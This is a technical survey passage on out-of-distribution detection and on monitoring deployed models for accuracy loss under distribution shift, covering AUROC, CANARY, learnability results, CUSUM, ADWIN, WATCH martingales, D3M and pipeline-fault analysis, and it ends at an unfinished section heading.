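AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, counting ties as half. It needs no threshold. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR@95) describes the detector at one threshold, and its meaning depends on which inputs a paper calls positive. Some papers call unfamiliar inputs positive, so the threshold catches 95 per cent of them and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. Others call familiar inputs positive, so the threshold accepts 95 per cent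 of them and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted. Random guessing gives an FPR@95 of 95 per cent under both conventions.

A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR@95. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the means differ by 2.33. The AUROC is then 0.95, but the FPR@95 is 25 per cent, whichever class is treated as positive.

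Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are real does. If a fraction π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a fraction t of those and a fraction f of familiar ones, then

P(unfamiliar | alarm) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs with false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9 per cent of alarms are real. If its scores were normally distributed, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.99. If the operator raised the threshold until only 1 familiar input in 1,000 caused a false alarm, the detector would catch 58 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, and 63 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

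Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. A clinic might accept having a radiologist check an extra 5 per cent of scans, but a driverless car can't brake for one image in twenty. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs become. If 1 input in 10 became unfamiliar, 68 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be real. The overall alarm rate would rise from 5 to 14 per cent, an increase that tests on whole batches of data can detect.

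### Uncertainty, distance and novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no better formula will repair detectors built on ordinary classifiers. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An OOD detector should decide whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution.
2. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. It has no reason to learn features that separate those classes from everything else.
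3. Scores based on class probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label to assign. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can get a confident label.
4. Scores based on distance measure how unusual the learned features are. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features if the classifier never learned what sets it apart.
5. Both types of score therefore make errors that a change of formula cannot remove.

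For the third premise, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. These images are familiar because they come from the training distribution, but their correct label is unclear and the networks were unsure about them. Scores based on uncertainty separated them from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as they were about familiar images, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 image networks, uncertainty scores set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

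For the fourth premise, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95 per cent of new pictures of these classes. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Presumably the network had learned to tell furry animals from two kinds of vehicle, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs.

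Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using features from both, which no real detector has. On the harder datasets, even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate examples it had not been trained on. The researchers call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, but the error is better read as an estimate than as a limit, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar features lay in the middle of a ring of familiar ones, a distance score could detect them even though a linear classifier could not.

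Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and an unfamiliar input differs from its class average by an extra 5 in a single direction. This adds about 25 to its squared distance from the average. With 32 features, the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 8, so an increase of 25 stands out. With 768 features, the standard deviation is 39, and the same increase is hard to detect.

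Li and colleagues measured this by keeping only the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features, and choosing the number of directions that worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the number. For one network, the directions that helped most with unfamiliar objects worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't simply reproduce this improvement.

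The usual remedies also fell short in their tests. Adding a "none of these" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that appeared in use. In one test, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10 per cent. Bayesian methods and ensembles capture uncertainty about a model's parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate. In a small experiment with a Bayesian final layer, adding familiar training data made detection worse.

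A model of the training inputs' density p(x) is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and the model provides only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives x = −2 and x = 2 the same density, although the second is much more likely to be unfamiliar. The perfect model has an AUROC of 0.855, while a badly wrong model with its mean far below zero scores 0.921 because it ranks larger values of x as more unfamiliar.

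### How far the argument reaches

Detectors often work well on inputs that differ greatly from the training data. Jaziri and colleagues tested several on networks trained with CIFAR-10, using shifts that included butterflies and handwritten digits, and AUROC was high throughout. Li and colleagues accept that the methods can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that success depends on the unfamiliar input happening to have unusual features or an uncertain label. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often unfamiliar inputs have either property in practice, and examples chosen to show failures can't establish that either.

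Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost any single score, there are different input distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, if a classifier is equally confident about indoor and outdoor photographs, its confidence can't be used to detect a shift from one to the other. But the shifts in the proof only change how often familiar inputs occur, so it doesn't show that a single score must miss a new kind of object. Their method, DISC, computes many statistics while a diffusion model removes noise from the input. It matched or surpassed leading detectors and could also identify the type of shift, which single scores did badly.

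Pretraining weakens the second premise. A network trained on a huge variety of images probably has features that separate dogs from cats, even if its final task involves only cats. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally helps, but find that it helps slowly. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the oracle's AUROC for unfamiliar objects was still more than 5 points below perfect, and the best real detector's was lower. For such networks, not knowing which features to use seems a bigger problem than lacking suitable ones.

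One can also reject the first premise and argue that the useful goal is to predict errors. On this view, it is right to flag an ambiguous familiar photograph, because the classifier may well be wrong about it, and it may be right to accept an unfamiliar input. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from a different dataset. They count this as a failure of detection, but that dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of the examples correctly.

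This reply works for shifts that leave the classes unchanged, and Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would rather have a model that works on a new hospital's images than one that flags them. The reply doesn't work for new classes, because when the three-class network classifies a dog as a cat, the input is unfamiliar and the answer is also wrong, so a failure predictor based on the same features has the same problem.

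### CANARY

Shin and Kim's failure-prediction detector, CANARY, adds a distance score to MSP because MSP reduces all the features to one number. At any input, MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves MSP almost unchanged. ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 768 features, therefore has 767 independent directions at each input in which a small step barely changes MSP. This count alone proves little, because any smooth single-number score has as many such directions. It only indicates where additional information might be found.

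Much of the information in those directions turned out to be redundant. Comparing an input only with training images of its predicted class, instead of all training images, raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when Shin and Kim used it alone. Once they combined it with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because MSP already reflects how well the features fit the predicted class. They therefore remove the main directions of variation, which carry most of the differences between classes, and measure distance in what remains:

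1. Find the 512 main directions in the features of correctly classified training images and subtract them from the input's features. This leaves the residual r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ), where V holds the directions and μ is the average feature vector.
2. Measure the distance from r(x) to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the residuals of correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
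3. Convert the distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger one. Convert MSP to s_m, the share that have no higher confidence.
4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. A low S indicates a likely error.

The developer chooses the weight w on validation data that contains no shifted images. If w is 0.9, for example, an image with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.01 gets S = −0.92, while one with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.5 gets −0.69. The classifier is more confident about the first image, but the image's residual is so unusual for its predicted class that CANARY ranks its prediction as more likely to be wrong.

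The table compares AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 77 shifts of ImageNet, for three of the five main networks tested.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Deep nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
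| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The scores developed for OOD detection are all worse than plain confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance even tends to rank wrong answers as more trustworthy.

CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, measured by excess AURC, the accuracy-adjusted area under the risk-coverage curve. It did so in 379 when measured by AUROC, with a largest loss of 0.0002. The AUROC gains in the table are small, from 0.08 to 0.88 percentage points. Excess AURC fell by about 1 per cent for ViT-B/16, 7 per cent for ConvNeXt-B and 11 per cent for EfficientNet-B4.

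The count of 382 is less impressive than it sounds because 375 of the 385 combinations involve artificial corruptions, with each type repeated at five intensities. CANARY also put a weight of between 0.70 and 0.95 on MSP, so its score seldom differs much from MSP alone. Still, it beat MSP more reliably than 18 other methods did, and it gained most on natural shifts, such as photographs that networks often misclassify and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes.

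CANARY helped more when MSP was weaker to begin with. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. On ordinary images, MSP predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.878 for the first version and 0.865 for the second. Under distribution shift, CANARY added 0.08 points for the first and 0.42 for the second. A developer can therefore use ordinary data to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding.

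CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class even in the residual. The dogs that shared their features with cats would probably be such a case. The tests also used only images from classes that the networks knew, so they do not show whether CANARY works on new classes.

### Which detector suits which network

The Mahalanobis distance was useless for one network in the table and fairly good for another. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) investigated such differences by comparing 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch with three methods, and on a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature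 space. The table gives the scores that most often ranked among the best.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors on familiar data | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Detecting near datasets | Energy and the highest class score | No consistent winner |
| Detecting middle datasets | Energy and distances to class averages or class boundaries | Errors in reconstructing the features from their main directions |
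| Detecting far datasets | Distances to class averages or class boundaries | Mostly the size of the residual |

The pattern was related to how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average. The clusters were tight in VGG-13, which makes distance to a class average informative, and looser in the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this geometry, all from training data, to predict which scores would suit a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best score on the predicted shortlist came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the best of all 22 scores than the strongest single score did.

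That comparison overstates the predictor's advantage, because each shortlist held about eight scores and only the best one counted. Random shortlists of the same length also beat the single score, though by less. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The developer would still have to choose one score from the shortlist without knowing the shift.

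In another experiment, they kept only the main directions of the training features, without using any unfamiliar data. This improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, so a developer can remove some irrelevant features without knowing what unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. The improved distance still did not rank among the best scores.

### When detection can be learned

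In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when any algorithm could succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They consider a set of possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm receives only familiar examples. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that its available rules allow as the examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

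If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, a rule's total error is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires a linear condition:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out, for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

In effect, a single rule must do as well as possible on both kinds of input. Suppose familiar temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 20 °C and unfamiliar ones from 10 to 30 °C. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But every rule makes errors between 10 and 20 °C, where both kinds occur. The best choice there depends on α, which cannot be estimated from familiar examples.

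Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are far too many possible images for that to help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar limits when success is measured by AUROC. It also shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang, Li and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

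In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition so that the number of examples needed can vary from one situation to another. Lack of overlap is still not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many situations. If the utility has recorded days at 5.0 and 5.1 °C, its records do not rule out that a day at 5.05 °C is unfamiliar.

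Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every input that the familiar distribution can produce. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, one can work out in advance how many examples are enough. Detection can also be learnable without this gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the probability densities are smooth.

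This rule is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theory supports a method already in use, provided the gap exists in the space where the detector measures distance. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no such gap between cats and dogs in its feature space.

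## Detecting that a deployed model has got worse

Deterioration monitoring means using a batch or stream of data to decide whether a deployed model's error has risen. A monitor can combine thousands of cases, so it can detect changes too small to notice in any single input. But without outcomes, it cannot detect some failures, however much data it collects.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

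Suppose the utility records n daily temperatures but never receives the demand figures. The heat pumps change how demand depends on temperature, but the temperatures have the same density p before and after. A monitor is a rule a(x₁, …, xₙ) that outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. If the temperatures are independent, the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = ∫ a(x₁, …, xₙ) p(x₁) ⋯ p(xₙ) dx₁ ⋯ dxₙ.

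Demand does not appear in this formula, so the probability is the same before and after the change. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the heat pumps, however large n is. Monitoring the model's predictions and confidence as well doesn't help, because the model computes both from the inputs.

The same proof works whenever P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. To detect such a change, the operator needs outcomes or some other information, such as sales figures for heat pumps. Many real concept shifts also alter the inputs a little, and a monitor may detect that, but the operator must still make an assumption about how the altered inputs relate to the model's error.

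### Tracking errors as they arrive

If outcomes arrive promptly, the operator can monitor the errors themselves. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, updates its running sum after each case by the rule

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. With k = 0.2, errors at the old rate tend to pull the sum back to zero, while errors at the new rate raise it by an average of 0.1 per case. If the alarm threshold is 4, detection takes roughly 40 cases. The operator has to choose k between the old and new error rates, which requires some idea of how large the change will be.

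The drift detection method (DDM) computes the error rate p over all t cases so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t), and stores the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest. It raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s. Detection is slower after a long history, because each new error changes the overall rate less. If a classifier has made errors on exactly 10 per cent of 1,000 cases and its error rate then rises to 30 per cent, DDM detects the rise after about 100 more cases. If the rise comes after 10,000 cases, DDM needs about 310.

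ADWIN, by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), discards history that no longer applies. It keeps a window of recent cases, splits it at many different points, and compares the error rates before and after each split. When the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. With its simplest threshold and a false-alarm setting of 1 per cent, ADWIN would detect the same rise after about 195 cases, whether the history held 1,000 cases or 10,000.

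### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even over an endless stream of data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game in which a player bets that the data have changed, and if the player becomes rich, the data probably have changed.

Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error. Its p-value is the share of scores that are higher than its own, counting every case so far including itself, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error therefore has a small p-value. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

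The bettor starts with a capital of 1. Suppose each step multiplies the capital by 1.6 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.4 otherwise. Without a shift, both results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. An operator who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm.

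Now suppose a shift makes the errors larger, so that 80 per cent of p-values fall below 0.5. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

per step. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the capital passes 100 after about 24 steps.

These multipliers are the best choice when 80 per cent of p-values fall below 0.5. If a milder shift put only 60 per cent there, the capital would tend to shrink and the alarm would probably never sound. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would detect this shift, but only after about 230 steps. The guarantee covers false alarms but not detection, which depends on how well the bets suit the shift.

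The bettor also loses money when there is no shift. Its capital typically falls by 20 per cent per step, so after 100 steps it is about 0.0000000002. If the shift came then, the alarm would take about 140 steps instead of 24. Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the capital among several bets, including an option not to bet. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect adds a new bettor with a capital of 1 at every step and raises the alarm when the bettors' combined capital reaches c. This gives a weaker guarantee, because false alarms will happen eventually, but the average wait for the first is at least c steps.

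### How WATCH adapts to mild shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale tests whether the data have changed at all, so it can raise an alarm when the change is harmless or even makes prediction easier. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm for others:

1. One martingale monitors the model's errors, and a second monitors only the inputs, using their distance to their nearest neighbours.
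2. When the second martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. From its output, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. WATCH then uses these ratios as weights when it computes p-values for the first martingale. If a certain kind of patient has become twice as common, past errors on such patients count twice.
4. If the weighted martingale still passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

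The two martingales together suggest a cause. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age.

| Martingale on inputs | Martingale on errors | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More young adults, a group well represented in training |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for reweighting | Patients much older than those in training |
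| Low | Alarm | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children |

The diagnosis can be wrong when two shifts coincide. If heat pumps spread during an unusually cold winter, both martingales could rise, and WATCH would attribute the problem to the weather. A shift that WATCH can adapt to may also be harmful. If a hospital receives more of the kind of patients its model has always predicted badly, the average error rises, but the weights account for the change, so WATCH widens its prediction intervals and may not raise an alarm.

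In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals still covered at least 90 per cent of outcomes, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH raised none and made its intervals narrower. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm under severe corruption but not under mild or moderate corruption. The ordinary martingale raised one even under mild corruption.

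Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with an earlier method that directly tracks how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals. They measured how many cases each method needed to detect a concept shift. Both had at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Direct tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
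| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The difference was much smaller under the weaker guarantee on the average wait for a false alarm, and there was practically none on the bicycle data. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weighting avoids unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

The first versions of the paper omitted a condition from the main theorem, that a shift may depend on past observations but not on their order. The current version adds the condition and gives a counterexample to the old statement. Covariate shift as WATCH models it meets the condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. WATCH needs the true outcome of every case it scores, which many operators receive late or never.

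### Two-sample tests on the inputs

When outcomes are unavailable, the simplest approach is to test whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test measures a difference between the old inputs and the new ones, such as the gap between their averages. To see how large a gap chance could produce, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and computes the gap for each split. If only 1 per cent of the random splits have a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

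A test on raw image pixels has to compare thousands of dimensions at once. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The outputs of an already trained classifier worked best on average.

A significant result is evidence that the inputs have changed, but it does not measure the effect on the model's accuracy. Suppose the utility's temperatures, spread between 0 and 20 °C, become half a degree warmer on average without leaving that range. With 100 independent readings, the change is smaller than one standard error, and the test will probably miss it. With 10,000, it is almost nine standard errors, and the test will almost certainly detect it. The forecast is exactly right in both cases. An operator with a lot of data will therefore get many alarms about changes that don't matter.

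Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers use input drift as a proxy for performance because labels arrive late. However, measures of drift correlate only weakly with actual losses of performance.

### D3M

To reduce alarms about harmless changes, a monitor can look for inputs on which equally good models disagree. If two models give different labels to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. When models agree on familiar data but disagree on new data, this suggests that the training data did not determine the right answers for the new data, as with the tumour classifiers that scored alike at familiar hospitals but very differently at a new one.

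Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. **Training.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each class score instead of a single number. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibration.** D3M draws m held-out inputs from the training distribution. It samples class scores from the last layer, converts them to probabilities and draws a label for each input. It does this K times, which imitates K alternative models, and computes how often each set of labels differs from the deployed model's predictions. It keeps the highest of the K disagreement rates, then repeats the process on many random batches to learn the normal range of that maximum.
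3. **Deployment.** D3M computes the same maximum on m unlabelled inputs from use. It raises an alarm if the result is above the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate.

In symbols, with ȳᵢ for the deployed model's prediction on input i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th sampled label, the monitored quantity is

φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}.

Suppose D3M tests 50 inputs at a time (m = 50) with a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent (α), and the maximum disagreement rate was below 16 per cent in nine-tenths of the calibration rounds. If one set of sampled labels now differs from the model's predictions on 11 of the 50 inputs, or 22 per cent, D3M raises an alarm.

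Scores sampled from the last layer alone mostly give the same prediction. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature and draw labels at random, which produces more disagreement. After calibration, the monitor doesn't need the training data or any retraining, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records on the device that runs the model.

### What the guarantees for D3M cover

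The proofs cover an idealised version of the method for two classes. This version searches all candidate models with low error on the training distribution for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues call a shift "deteriorating" if some such candidate disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new inputs than on the old. If no such candidate exists, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

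If the largest rise in any candidate's disagreement rate is ξ, the number of new inputs needed for reliable detection is proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ε is the deployed model's error rate on familiar data. With ε at 5 per cent, a shift with ξ = 0.2 needs about four times as many inputs as one with ξ = 0.3. Detection can also fail no matter how many inputs arrive, because the test compares the highest disagreement rate before and after the shift. If the model is poorly trained, that rate may already be so high on familiar data that it does not rise.

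All this is useful only if disagreement indicates error. The paper assumes that the labelling rule has not changed, which excludes the heat pumps. If the candidates include the true rule, a rise in error implies a rise in disagreement. The paper's condition for the reverse implication is that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But total variation distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between two distributions. Disagreement is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no actual shift can meet the condition.

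The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, but not every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged. In the cold snap, the utility's line was right, but a curve that bent at freezing would have fitted the old records equally well and disagreed with the line. An ideal disagreement monitor that included such curves would have raised an alarm. The alarm may still be reasonable, because nobody could have known from the records that the line would continue to hold.

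### D3M on image and clinical data

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the shift is known to harm accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and the Camelyon17 tissue images. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected, first with 10 inputs per batch and then with 50. All methods used a significance level of 10 per cent. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during deployment because it retrains networks then.

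| Method | Heart disease | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the classifier's outputs | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 |
| Classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new | 0.15 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 |
| Detectron | 0.24 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

The two tests for changed inputs detected the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images at rates close to or below the permitted false-alarm rate, because the images look so much like the originals. Both disagreement methods detected most batches of 50. On the heart data, however, D3M's detection rate varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for batches of 50. A hospital that trained the monitor once could have got a much better or worse one than the average suggests.

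The most realistic test used records from general internal medicine, where a model predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Its performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the shift. D3M was therefore most useful in the first test, where no action was needed.

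### Estimating accuracy without labels

After an alarm, an operator usually wants to know how accurate the model now is. One popular method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 90 per cent of validation cases, for example, the threshold might be 0.6 because 90 per cent of those cases have confidence above 0.6. If only 75 per cent of new cases are above 0.6, the method estimates an accuracy of 75 per cent. Another method uses agreement between pairs of models, because agreement after a shift often has a linear relationship with agreement before it, much as accuracy does.

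For ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| New ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 |
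| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective if its correlation is above 0.7. The confidence threshold was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20, including many natural shifts, so the best methods do better than the ten-method average suggests. But the failures are concentrated in important cases. On the three datasets that test a single disadvantaged group, at most one of the ten methods was effective.

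A likely reason is that models make high-confidence errors on these groups. A classifier trained on photographs in which nearly all blond people are women will often classify a blond man as not blond, with high confidence. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset by object class, without any misleading feature, the methods worked well. Confidence can thus help estimate the errors a model makes when it is uncertain, but not those it makes by relying on a misleading feature.

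The correlations also measure only how well a method ranks the models. A method that estimated every model's accuracy 20 points too high would have a perfect correlation, but it would mislead an operator deciding whether to switch off a single model.

### Faults in the data pipeline

The inputs can also change because the software that prepares them has broken. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. If the software fails to match customers with their listening history, it may record their activity as zero, even though they are no more likely to cancel than before. Recorded activity falls in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model, while the second requires fixing the software.

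Methods that estimate performance without labels usually assume that the data changed for one reason. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, so it gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only how their data is recorded has changed, so it pairs current customers with old ones and keeps the old labels. Leest and colleagues compared both methods with the assumption that performance had stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

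| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity recorded as zero for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming no change was better than either method.

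Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on old data with known labels:

1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as a flag for each failed match, to find out which features are faulty and how often.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data. If a customer's age is now missing in 60 per cent of cases and the software fills in a default value, do the same to 60 per cent of the old cases.
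3. Reweight the old cases so that the features without faults have the same distribution as they do now.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Engineers can estimate how much a repair would help by recalculating the model's accuracy without that fault. If the model is right on 78 per cent of the altered cases with every fault present, and on 84 per cent with all the other faults but not the failed match, repairing the match would raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Engineers can then repair the most harmful fault first, which may not be the one that changed the data most.

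Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 real datasets after adding faults such as missing values, outdated activity figures and changed category codes. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the benefit of repairs. In the main experiments, however, the method was given information about every fault. In use, engineers would have to record the right information, and the method would treat an unrecorded fault as a change in the customers. It also assumes that customers with similar values for the fault-free features still behave as they did before, so the estimate would not change if a cheaper competitor made all of them more likely to cancel.

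### Prediction-powered monitoring with a few labels

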